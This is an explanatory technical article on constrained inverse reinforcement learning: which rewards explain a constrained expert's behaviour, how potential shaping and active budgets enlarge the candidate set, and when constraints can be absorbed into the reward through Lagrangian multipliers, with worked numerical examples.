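# Identifying and transferring rewards in constrained inverse reinforcement learning

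## What constrained inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, an observer has a record of how an expert behaves, such as a helicopter pilot or a physician choosing treatments, and tries to recover the reward that the expert was pursuing. Constrained IRL covers the case where the expert also keeps within limits that the observer already knows, such as a cap on the time a robot may spend in unsafe places.

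The problem of inferring objectives from behaviour is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility functions from observed choices. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem to machine learning researchers. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then gave three algorithms for it and described a difficulty that has occupied the field since. A large set of rewards makes the same observed behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy.

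Copying the expert would be easier than recovering the expert's reward. Behavioural cloning fits a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, directly to the demonstrations without using rewards. This may be enough for an agent that will work in the expert's own environment. Even some methods that infer a reward do not need the true one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's unknown reward, although it may never recover that reward.

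Researchers try to recover the reward because it may still apply when the environment changes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a cloned policy is tied to the environment it came from, while a reward can in principle transfer to environments that nobody has demonstrated in. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a reward learned from one car in one city and reused to train a different car in another. Cao and colleagues connect the idea to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules shift when a government changes its policy, so forecasts built on the old rules go wrong. Owain Evans and a co-author, writing on the Alignment Forum, were interested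 in IRL for AI safety reasons, because Russell and others had proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values.

Constrained inverse reinforcement learning takes the constraints as known and tries to recover the reward. It is easily confused with inverse *constrained* reinforcement learning, which fits unknown constraint functions to the demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) motivates this second problem by noting that experts often cannot state the limits they respect.

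### The constrained decision problem

The usual model of choice over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. It receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The probabilities P are called the dynamics, or transition law. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

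The arithmetic uses one small environment with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. "Stay" always leaves the agent where it is, and "switch" always moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs and budgets to a Markov decision process. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) takes this model from Altman (1999). Each state-action pair has one or more constraint costs, collected in Ψ. The expected discounted total of each cost, multiplied by 1 − γ, may not exceed its budget, and the budgets are collected in b. In the two-state environment, a cost of 1 for each step in state 1 and a budget of 0.5 would mean that the agent may spend at most half of its discounted time there. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run may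 exceed it.

A change of variable makes all this easier to handle. The occupancy measure μ of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. If an agent starts in state 0, switches immediately and then stays in state 1 forever, its occupancy measure is 0.1 on "switch in state 0" and 0.9 on "stay in state 1", because the first step carries a tenth of the discounted weight. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total share of state s recovers the policy, at least in states the agent visits. After the same scaling by 1 − γ, the expected discounted reward is the weighted sum r·μ, and the cost totals are Ψ·μ.

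Only some tables of shares are possible, since an agent can spend time in a state only if it started there or moved there. The Bellman flow equations do this bookkeeping. For every state s,

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′)

where ν₀ is the distribution of the starting state and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). With these pieces the expert's problem fits on one line:

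maximise r·μ − f(μ) over all μ ≥ 0 that satisfy the flow equations and Ψ·μ ≤ b

The term f is a convex penalty called a regulariser. The problem is not generally convex in the policy, but in terms of μ it has a concave objective and linear constraints, so convex analysis applies. For the version without f, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* had already shown that time-invariant policies are sufficient and can be found with a linear program. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that a strictly convex penalty on action probabilities is also strictly convex in μ, so the regularised problem has exactly one optimal occupancy measure if any policy meets the budgets.

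### Why the model makes the expert random

If f were zero, any constant reward would make every policy optimal, so it would be a formally correct but useless answer to every IRL problem. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert always does and 0 for everything else would also be formally correct, but it only restates the policy. Ng and Russell added heuristics that favour the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. These heuristics select one reward, but they give no particular reason to think the expert had the same one.

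The common remedy today is to change the model of the expert. Let f(μ) be −β times the average entropy of the expert's choices, where the entropy of a choice is −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is largest when all actions are equally likely, so the expert now gains from randomness as well as from reward, and the weight β > 0 sets the exchange rate. In an unconstrained problem the best policy has a simple form:

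π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, including future entropy, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] is the value of taking action a there. Every action has nonzero probability, which falls exponentially with the value the expert gives up by choosing it. The expert approaches a perfect maximiser as β shrinks and chooses more uniformly as β grows.

For the two buttons, let β = 1 and let the reward be 1 for every step in state 1 and 0 for every step in state 0 (the "location reward" from here on). Both states offer the same destinations, so the value of being in state 1 is exactly 1 higher than that of being in state 0. Discounting by one step reduces this difference to 0.9. The odds that the expert chooses state 1 as its next state are therefore e^0.9, about 2.46 to 1, which is a probability of 0.71 from either state.

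Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) interpret this as a model of bounded rationality, in which the expert makes mistakes but rarely ones that lose much reward. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that with β = 1 the same behaviour comes from an expert who never errs but whose rewards include private random shocks, one per action and step, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). Econometricians have worked with this version for decades as dynamic discrete choice. An observer cannot distinguish the two explanations from any record of states and actions, so an apparently wrong action could be a mistake or could have a reason that the model leaves out.

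Either way, the randomness has to take one particular form. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, concede that human demonstrations are rarely either optimal or random in this precise way. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless described the entropy-based version as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Two advantages help explain its popularity. First, each reward predicts a single policy. A constant reward predicts an even coin flip between the buttons, so it fits only an expert who behaves like that. Second, an observer who knows β can use the frequency of each choice to calculate differences in value. Odds of 2.46 to 1 imply a gap of 0.9, whereas an expert who always heads for state 1 would reveal only that the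 gap is positive.

### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward leave no trace in behaviour even under this model. Pick any number η(s) for each state, a "potential", and add to the reward

η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

where the expectation is over the next state under the dynamics P. This is potential shaping. In effect the agent collects the potential of the state it is leaving and owes the discounted potential of the state it enters. With η = (0, 1), that is η(0) = 0 and η(1) = 1, the added rewards in the two-state environment are these:

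| State | Button | Next state | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| 0 | switch | 1 | 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9 |
| 1 | stay | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 1 | switch | 0 | 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 |

Over a whole run, the bonus of 1 for leaving state 1 gives no advantage, because the other rewards offset it. An agent that starts in state 0, switches and then stays in state 1 forever receives −0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at each step after that. The later rewards are worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 when they begin, or 0.9 discounted to the start, so the total is 0. An agent that starts in state 0 and switches at every step receives discounted rewards of −0.9, 0.9 × 1, 0.81 × (−0.9), 0.729 × 1 and so on, which cancel in pairs. Starting from state 1, the total is 1 whether the agent stays forever (0.1 × 10) or leaves at once and never returns.

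The general argument takes one line. Along any run the discounted sum is

[η(s₀) − γη(s₁)] + γ[η(s₁) − γη(s₂)] + γ²[η(s₂) − γη(s₃)] + …

and everything cancels except η(s₀), because the leftover term γᵗη(sₜ) shrinks to nothing. (Where the dynamics involve chance, the same holds on average.) The sum is the potential of the starting state under every policy, and no policy can influence where it starts. In terms of occupancy measures, the flow equations imply that shaping adds the same amount, (1 − γ) ν₀·η, to the score of every feasible μ. The ranking of policies stays as it was, and so does the entropy term.

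The possible shaping changes for given dynamics form a linear space called the shaping subspace U. It has one dimension per state, because the potential η(s) can be chosen freely in each state. U includes constant shifts of the reward, because a potential equal to c everywhere adds (1 − γ)c everywhere. With two states, U has two dimensions and consists of all sums of a constant and a multiple of the table above.

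In a classic result, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy and that, rescaling aside, any other change to the reward risks altering it unless one assumes more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit a similar result to Porteus in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to know which extra rewards a designer can add to speed up training without changing the optimal policy. For someone trying to infer a reward, the same theorem is a limitation because it describes differences between rewards that the expert's behaviour will never show.

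### What an unconstrained expert reveals

With entropy regularisation, and without constraints, potential shaping is the whole of the ambiguity. The reasoning is short. Taking logarithms in the formula for π gives β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and writing out Q gives

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, γ and β knows everything on the right-hand side except V. The last two terms are a shaping change with V as the potential. Cao and colleagues proved that V cannot be recovered from this information, because replacing V with any function v gives a reward for which the observed policy is optimal and v is the value function. The candidate set, meaning all rewards under which the expert is optimal, is therefore β log π + U. Since the true reward is in this set, the set also equals the true reward plus U.

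Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A reward over n states and k actions has nk values, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state. In the two-state environment, the observer has to recover four reward values from two independent probabilities.

Skalse and colleagues reached the matching conclusion for a wider class of rewards that may also depend on the next state. These rewards have an additional ambiguity, because behaviour reveals only the average reward over next states, and shifting reward between those states can leave the average unchanged. For rewards of the form r(s, a), the only ambiguity is potential shaping. Economists had studied the question earlier, and Kang treats identification in this model as a classical result of Magnac and Thesmar from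 2002. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still starts from the premise that a single environment only partly identifies the reward.

The result assumes fully observed behavior, meaning that the observer has the expert's exact action probabilities in every state. Cao and colleagues justify this assumption for a very long record in which the expert can get from any state to any other. If the expert can't reach some states, the demonstrations contain no information about rewards there.

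The remaining ambiguity is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. The location reward gives 1 for each step in state 1. Subtracting the shaping terms in the table leaves a reward of 0.9 for pressing "switch" in state 0, 0.9 for pressing "stay" in state 1, and nothing for the other two presses. An expert with this button reward also heads for state 1 with probability 0.71, so we couldn't tell from even an infinite record of behaviour whether an expert likes being in state 1 or likes pressing those buttons. Cao and colleagues similarly describe the fundamental challenge of IRL as separating immediate rewards from preferences over future states.

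### Identifying a reward and transferring it

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity of a data source with the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. To compute a good policy for the same environment, any candidate reward will do. The location reward and the button reward both recover the expert's policy.

If the buttons are rewired so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it in place, an agent with the location reward presses the opposite buttons and still heads for state 1 with probability 0.71. An agent with the button reward still presses "switch" in state 0 and "stay" in state 1, each with probability 0.71. These presses now keep it in state 0 or take it there, so it seeks out state 0 instead of state 1. The added rewards are no longer a shaping change under the new dynamics, because U depends on P.

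Ng and colleagues could call potential shaping harmless in general because their rewards may depend on the next state. Written that way, the button reward is 0.9 for *arriving* in state 1, and it still works after the rewiring. But an observer cannot count on inferring the reward in that form. In the original environment, pressing "stay" in state 0 never leads to state 1, so the inferred reward for that transition could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, with next-state rewards, the data leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

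An inferred reward can be assessed for identification and generalisation. A reward is identified up to a constant if every candidate differs from the true reward only by the same number added everywhere. No stronger identification is possible from behaviour, because a constant never affects it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) say that IRL generalises to a set of new dynamics and budgets if all candidates have the same optimal occupancy measures in every one of them. Identification up to a constant is sufficient for this. Whether weaker identification is also sufficient depends on which new environments are considered.

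Exact agreement is hard to achieve with finite data, so the same two researchers proposed a tolerant version in 2024. An inferred reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, in every environment in the set, its optimal policy loses at most ε, measured by the true reward plus the entropy term. In the rewired example, suppose the location reward is the true one and the agent starts in state 0. The optimal policy spends 0.64 of its discounted time in state 1, while the policy from the button reward spends 0.26 there. The two policies are equally random, so the entropy terms cancel and the loss is 0.38, on a scale where the best conceivable reward is 1. A reward that reproduces the expert perfectly in the original environment can therefore do very badly when the dynamics change. Observing the expert under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can remove the shaping ambiguity.

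Constraints affect both questions. The budget b can change as well as the dynamics, for instance when an operator relaxes a safety limit, and a useful reward should predict how the expert would act under the new limit. The candidate set also grows when a constraint is active, meaning that the expert uses the whole budget, because an observer cannot tell how much further the expert would have gone without the limit.

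## Working out which rewards explain the expert's behaviour

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) gave an exact description of the candidate set, which shows how much an active constraint enlarges it. The set is the sum of four parts: a starting point that depends on the regulariser, the shaping subspace U, non-negative multiples of the active constraint costs, and a term for state-action pairs that the expert never uses. The unconstrained set, β log π + U, is the special case in which the last two parts are zero.

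As in the unconstrained case, the observer must know the expert's behaviour exactly. With constraints, the observer must also know the costs and budgets. The description also assumes the expert is optimal for some reward.

### One choice with a cap

The smallest useful example, from the same paper, has one state and two actions. With a single state, the agent's choices don't affect the future, so the occupancy measure is just the pair of action probabilities. Potential shaping only adds the same constant to both rewards, and behaviour depends only on the difference between them. Suppose the reward is 0 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, β = 1, and the constraint allows action 2 at most three quarters of the time.

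Write x for the probability of action 2. The expert then solves

maximise 2x − x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) over 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.75

The slope of this objective is 2 − ln(x / (1 − x)). Without the cap, the expert would raise x until the slope reached zero, at odds of e² ≈ 7.39 to 1, or x ≈ 0.88. The cap stops the expert at x = 0.75, so the expert plays (1/4, 3/4). The odds there are 3 to 1 and the slope is 2 − ln 3 ≈ 0.90, so the expert would still gain from playing action 2 more often.

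Suppose the observer does not know that the gap is 2. For an unknown gap g, the slope at the cap is g − ln 3. If g is below ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the slope is negative and the expert chooses action 2 less often than the cap allows. If g is at least ln 3, the expert chooses action 2 with probability exactly 0.75. The candidate set therefore consists of all rewards that make action 2 better by at least ln 3, which includes the true gap of 2 but also a gap of 100. Without the cap, the observer would have seen odds of 7.39 to 1 and recovered the gap of 2 exactly by taking the logarithm.

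The capped record contains very little information. The observer already knew that x could not exceed 0.75, and learns from the behaviour only that the expert wanted to reach that limit.

### From the optimality condition to the candidate set

The same reasoning works for any number of states. The slope becomes a vector, r − ∇f(μᴱ), where μᴱ is the expert's occupancy measure and the gradient ∇f lists how fast the regulariser's penalty rises with each state-action share. Suppose the expert moved a small fraction t of the way from μᴱ towards another feasible occupancy measure μ. The feasible set is convex, so every point along the way is feasible too, and the objective changes by approximately

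t (r − ∇f(μᴱ)) · (μ − μᴱ)

If this is positive for even one feasible μ, the expert could do better by moving towards it. If it is zero or negative for all of them, no small move helps, and because the objective is concave no large move helps either. So r is a candidate exactly when

(r − ∇f(μᴱ)) · (μ − μᴱ) ≤ 0 for every feasible μ

The vectors h that satisfy h · (μ − μᴱ) ≤ 0 for every feasible μ form the normal cone of the feasible set at μᴱ. They point out of the set, since each makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every feasible move from μᴱ. The condition on r is therefore that r equals the gradient plus some member of the normal cone.

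In the capped example, an expert at (1/4, 3/4) can only move towards less of action 2, in the direction (1, −1). The normal cone there is the set of pairs (h₁, h₂) with h₂ ≥ h₁. The gradient is about (−0.39, 0.71), so its second entry exceeds its first by 1.10. Adding any pair from the cone gives a gap of at least 1.10, as before.

To find the normal cone in general, take the conditions that define the feasible set one at a time.

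Because of the flow equations, shaping adds the same amount to the score of every occupancy measure, so a shaping change scores zero on any move from one occupancy measure to another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) describe U, the set of shaping changes, as perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures. The negative of a shaping change also scores zero, so the normal cone contains all of U.

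An active budget rules out any move from μᴱ that would raise its cost. So Ψᵢ · (μ − μᴱ) ≤ 0 for every feasible μ, and the cone contains the cost vector Ψᵢ and all its non-negative multiples. A budget that the expert has not used up adds nothing to the cone, because the expert could raise or lower that cost slightly without reaching the limit.

Shares of time cannot be negative, so if the expert never uses a pair (s, a), every move either keeps that pair's share at zero or raises it. The cone therefore also contains the vector with −1 at that pair and zeros elsewhere.

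Finitely many linear equations and inequalities define the feasible set, and for sets of this type every member of the normal cone is a sum of these pieces. The candidate set is therefore

∂f(μᴱ) + U + C(μᴱ) + E(μᴱ)

where adding sets means taking every sum of one member from each. C(μᴱ) contains all combinations of the active costs with non-negative weights. E(μᴱ) contains all vectors that are zero or negative on unused pairs and zero everywhere else. The symbol ∂f stands for the subgradients of f, a generalisation of the gradient to functions with kinks: a subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches f at the given point and lies nowhere above it. Where f is smooth, the gradient is the only one.

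Every candidate reward starts from the gradient, which accounts for the expert's exact mixture of actions. The observer may then add any shaping change, raise the reward of whatever an active constraint limits, in proportion to how much it counts towards the limit, and lower the reward of anything the expert never does. All rewards built this way are candidates, and there are no others. If the observer allows only rewards from some restricted class, the candidates are those that lie in the class.

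For entropy regularisation, the gradient at (s, a) is β log π(a | s), up to a constant that U absorbs. The first two terms are then the familiar answer to the unconstrained problem.

### The two buttons under a budget

The shaping ambiguity and the constraint ambiguity appear together in the two-state environment. The following example is calculated from the theorem and is not in the paper. The agent starts in state 0 and receives the location reward (1 for each step in state 1), with β = 1 and the budget that allows at most half of the discounted time in state 1. An unconstrained expert would spend 0.64 of the discounted time there, so the budget is active.

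The first step is always in state 0 and carries a tenth of the weight. To spend half of the time in state 1, the expert must therefore pick it as the next state with probability 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, or odds of 1.25 to 1. An unconstrained expert with a reward of x per step in state 1 would have odds of e^(0.9x), so the observed odds match x = ln(1.25) / 0.9 ≈ 0.25. Starting from this reward, adding multiples of the cost vector only raises x, because the cost vector also has a 1 for every step in state 1.

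The candidates are all rewards that assign at least 0.25 per step to state 1, where the true value is 1, plus any shaping change. The equivalent button reward is now at least 0.22 per press instead of exactly 0.9. A reward in this environment has four dimensions. Two are free because of shaping, a third has only a lower bound because the budget is active, and the expert's behaviour fixes the last.

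### Regularisers that leave actions unused

The term E(μᴱ) was zero in both examples because entropy keeps every action in use. As the probability of an action approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, so the first tiny bit of probability brings an entropy gain that outweighs any finite loss of reward. A regulariser with this property is steep. In the version of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, f must be differentiable inside its domain, and its gradient must grow without bound along any sequence that approaches an occupancy measure with a zero entry. Under a steep regulariser the candidate set shrinks to

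∇f(μᴱ) + U + C(μᴱ)

and if no budget is active, the observer can identify the reward up to potential shaping. This extends the result of Cao and colleagues, who had proved it for entropy.

The two authors show that relative entropy is also steep. It penalises departures from a known reference policy π₀ rather than from even odds, so it suits an expert with known habits. Its gradient is β log(π / π₀). If an unconstrained expert plays two actions 3 to 1, the inferred reward gap is 1.10 under plain entropy, but zero under relative entropy if 3 to 1 was already the expert's habit.

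Many other regularisers are not steep, and for them the observer can lose identification up to shaping without any constraint at all. The paper's example keeps the rewards (0, 2), removes the cap and replaces entropy with half the squared length of μ. The expert now maximises

2x − ½(x² + (1 − x)²)

with slope 3 − 2x. This is still 1 at x = 1, so the expert always plays action 2. For an unknown gap g the slope at x = 1 is g − 1, and every gap of 1 or more produces the same behaviour. In terms of the theorem, the gradient at (0, 1) is (0, 1) and action 1 goes unused, so the observer may lower its reward as far as desired. The requirement that probabilities cannot be negative works just like an active budget here.

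A non-steep regulariser does not always cause this loss. If the gap g lies strictly between −1 and 1, the squared-length expert plays action 2 with probability (1 + g) / 2, so it uses both actions and reveals g exactly. A steep regulariser guarantees this for every reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour name two more cases without the guarantee: sparse Tsallis entropy, which leads to policies that use few actions, and no regulariser at all.

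The case without a regulariser allows a check against other work. With f = 0 and no constraints, the theorem leaves U + E(μᴱ), that is, any shaping change minus any non-negative penalty on unused pairs. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same form for problems with a fixed number of steps:

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a) × (1 if the expert never plays a in s, otherwise 0)

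Here V is arbitrary, A is any non-negative function, and both may change from step to step. The formula comes from *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which interprets the value terms as reward shaping and works from advantages (the value an agent gains or loses by deviating for one step) rather than from normal cones. The two derivations differ only for states the expert never reaches. Metelli and colleagues let the observer query the expert in any state, so the expert's choice must be optimal in those states too. The theorem instead compares occupancy measures, so an expert who never visits a state gives no evidence about choices there.

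Metelli and colleagues also point out that, for an unregularised expert, only whether the expert plays an action matters, not how often. With a regulariser, the frequencies also give information about the size of reward gaps. The table applies the theorem to the one-state problem with a true gap of 2. The entries for f = 0 and the capped entry for squared length are calculations.

| Regulariser | Share of action 2, no cap | Inferred gap | Share of action 2, cap 0.75 | Inferred gap |
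|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.88 | exactly 2 | 0.75 | at least 1.10 |
| Half squared length | 1 | at least 1 | 0.75 | at least 0.5 |
| None (f = 0) | 1 | at least 0 | 0.75 | at least 0 |

Three experts with the same reward and cap have identical behaviour, as the fourth column shows, yet they support three different conclusions. The lower bound depends as much on the assumed regulariser as on the data.

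### Observing the expert under several budgets

An observer may be able to watch the same expert before and after an operator changes a limit. The paper does not work through this case, but the theorem gives the answer directly. In the one-state problem with entropy regularisation, an active cap of c on action 2 shows that the gap is at least ln(c / (1 − c)). An inactive cap shows the gap exactly. For a true gap of 2, the calculation gives these results:

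| Cap on action 2 | Share of action 2 | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | at least −1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | at least 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | at least 1.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | at least 1.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | exactly 2 |

Under the tightest cap in the table, the observer cannot tell which action the expert prefers. Looser caps raise the bound. The remaining gap between the bound and the true value equals the multiplier ξ, the penalty per unit of cost that would make an unconstrained agent behave the same way. The multiplier is 0.90 at a cap of 0.75 and 0.27 at 0.85, and it reaches zero once the cap no longer affects the expert's behaviour.

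The true reward must lie in the candidate set of every record, so the observer can combine records by keeping only the rewards that appear in all the sets. When the budgets all limit the same cost, the record with the loosest budget rules out every reward that the others do, so a record at a cap of 0.75 adds nothing to one at 0.85. This is awkward for safety applications, since the most informative record comes from the expert allowed to incur the most cost.

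Limits on different costs can complement each other. Suppose three actions have rewards 0, 1 and 1, and the probability of action 2 is capped at 0.3. The expert then plays them with probabilities of about 0.19, 0.30 and 0.51. The cap doesn't change the odds between actions 1 and 3, so action 3 is still e times as likely as action 1, and the observer can work out the difference in their rewards exactly. For action 2, the observer learns only that its reward is at least 0.47 above that of action 1. A second record, with the cap on action 3 instead, gives the exact difference between actions 1 and 2. Together the two records identify the reward up to a constant, even though the expert was up against a limit both times. Each record leaves a half-line of extra candidates along its own cost, and because the two costs point in different directions, the half-lines share only the true reward.

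With more than one state, any collection of budgets can identify the reward only up to shaping at best. This is because U depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, not on the budgets. Each record's candidate set contains every reward formed by adding an element of U to the true reward, so the intersection of these sets contains them too. In the two-state environment, the location reward and the button reward produce the same behaviour under every budget, as long as the buttons' effects stay the same.

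If only the budgets change, the ambiguity from shaping doesn't affect predictions of the expert's behaviour, but the ambiguity from an active constraint can. In the one-state problem, candidate rewards with gaps of 1.10 and 5 both fit the expert's recorded behaviour under a cap of 0.75. Without the cap, they predict that the expert plays action 2 with probability 0.75 and 0.99 respectively.

### Outright bans

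A limit can also forbid an action outright in a particular state. The constrained model represents this with a cost of 1 on that state-action pair and a budget of zero, a case the theorem does not cover.

The theorem requires strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it in their proofs, some policy must stay strictly below every budget and give every state-action pair a positive share of time. The proof needs this condition to separate the regulariser, which contributes ∂f, from the feasible set, which contributes the normal cone. A footnote relaxes the condition so that the budgets need no slack, but with entropy as the regulariser, some feasible policy must still use every state-action pair.

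A ban violates both versions. The share of the banned pair must be exactly zero, so there is no slack and no feasible policy uses the pair. The formula then fails in the one-state problem. With a cap of zero on action 2, the expert plays (1, 0) under every reward, so every reward is a candidate. But entropy has an infinite slope at (1, 0) and so no subgradient there, and the formula returns an empty set. The limit of small caps gives the right answer. With a cap of 0.01, we can conclude only that the gap is at least −4.60, and this bound falls to −∞ as the cap goes to zero, so every reward remains a candidate.

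A sensible repair is to delete the banned pair from the available actions and apply the theorem to the rest. The remaining rewards then have a candidate set of the usual form, and the deleted reward can take any value. The observer learns more about a pair that the expert could have used but never did, because the expert's choice puts an upper limit on how attractive that pair can be.

Related results without constraints lead to the same conclusion. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identification result to continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps. It proves that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a shaping change plus any change on state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero. Villin and colleagues add that more demonstrations under the same dynamics, however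 many, will not resolve this ambiguity.

Bans can make states unreachable, so a ban may remove evidence about rewards well beyond that of the banned pair. Suppose the agent in the two-state environment starts in state 0 and a rule bans "switch" there. The agent can then only press "stay", so its behaviour gives no evidence about any of the four rewards.

The missing values matter most when the learner can take actions that the expert could not. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies a case in which the demonstrator can choose only from a limited set of actions at each state. The robot may not know which actions are in that set, but it can take any action and could outperform the demonstrator by using the others. The demonstrations contain no direct evidence about the rewards for these extra actions, so some structural assumption is unavoidable. The paper uses one to separate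 learning the reward from the demonstrator's restricted actions.

### Why known constraints do not narrow the candidates

For the same observed behaviour, taking the constraints into account can add candidate rewards but never rules any out. A reward is a candidate if it makes the expert's behaviour the best of the options open to the expert, and constraints only remove options. Any reward that makes μᴱ the best of all occupancy measures therefore also makes it the best of the feasible ones. In the formula, an active constraint adds the term C(μᴱ), while an inactive constraint changes nothing.

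An observer who knows about the cap gets a set of candidate rewards that contains the true one. When the expert plays (1/4, 3/4), this observer can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10. An observer who does not know about the cap will read the odds of 3 to 1 as a gap of exactly 1.10, which is wrong.

The same thing happens whenever the constraints change what the expert does. If the true reward were in the unconstrained candidate set, the observed behaviour would also be optimal without the constraints. Since the regularised problem has only one optimum, removing the constraints would then leave the behaviour unchanged. So an observer who leaves out a constraint that changed the expert's behaviour always excludes the true reward, however much data there is. A reward inferred without the constraints can still reproduce the expert's behaviour under the original budget, which is why some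 observers include the constraint's effect in the reward instead of modelling the constraint separately.

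## Deciding whether to model the constraints or let the reward absorb them

In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that if the regulariser is strictly convex and Slater's condition holds, a constrained expert with reward r behaves the same as an unconstrained agent with reward r − Ψξ, where ξ contains one multiplier per constraint. Because this new reward absorbs the constraints, an ordinary IRL algorithm can search for it without using the costs or budgets.

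Letting the reward absorb the constraints simplifies the algorithm and does no harm if the environment stays the same. But the penalty that replaces the constraints is specific to one environment and may be wrong in another.

### How a price replaces a budget

The proof uses Lagrangian duality. For any ξ ≥ 0, define

L(μ, ξ) = r·μ − f(μ) + ξ·(b − Ψ·μ)

The agent may now exceed the budget, but L falls by ξ for each unit over the budget and rises by ξ for each unit under it. Let g(ξ) be the largest value of L over all occupancy measures, including those that exceed the budget. For a feasible μ, the last term is zero or positive, so L is at least as large as the original objective. Therefore g(ξ) is an upper bound on what the constrained expert can achieve, and the dual problem is to find the ξ that minimizes this bound.

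In the one-state problem with a gap of 2, a cap of 0.75 on action 2 and β = 1, the bound is

g(ξ) = ln(1 + e^(2 − ξ)) + 0.75ξ

The bound equals 2.127 at ξ = 0 and 2.193 at ξ = 2, and its minimum is 2.062, at ξ = 2 − ln 3 ≈ 0.90. The capped expert's reward of 1.5 and entropy of 0.562 also add up to 2.062, so the lowest bound equals the expert's value. This equality is called strong duality, and Slater's condition guarantees it for every problem of this kind.

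Let μ* be the constrained optimum and ξ* the best multipliers. L(μ*, ξ*) is the expert's value plus ξ*·(b − Ψ·μ*), and this second term cannot be negative. By strong duality, the expert's value equals the maximum of L(·, ξ*), so the second term must be zero and μ* must attain that maximum. A constraint with slack therefore has a multiplier of zero, and only active constraints change the reward. Since ξ*·b is constant, maximising L(·, ξ*) is the same as solving the unconstrained problem with reward r − Ψξ*. Strict convexity gives this problem only one solution, so the unconstrained agent must behave like the expert.

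For the capped expert, the absorbed reward is (0, 1.10) instead of (0, 2). In the two-state environment, where the constraint allows at most half the time in state 1, the multiplier is about 0.75, so the absorbed reward for each step in state 1 is about 0.25 instead of 1.

### Why the equivalence needs a regulariser

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an example in which the equivalence fails. The rewards are (0, 1), the cap on action 2 is again 3/4, and there is no regulariser. The expert plays action 2 as often as the cap allows, for a value of 3/4. The bound g(ξ) is 1 − ξ/4 up to ξ = 1 and 3ξ/4 after that, so its minimum is 3/4, at ξ = 1. (The paper prints 1/2 for this value, but its own formula gives 3/4.)

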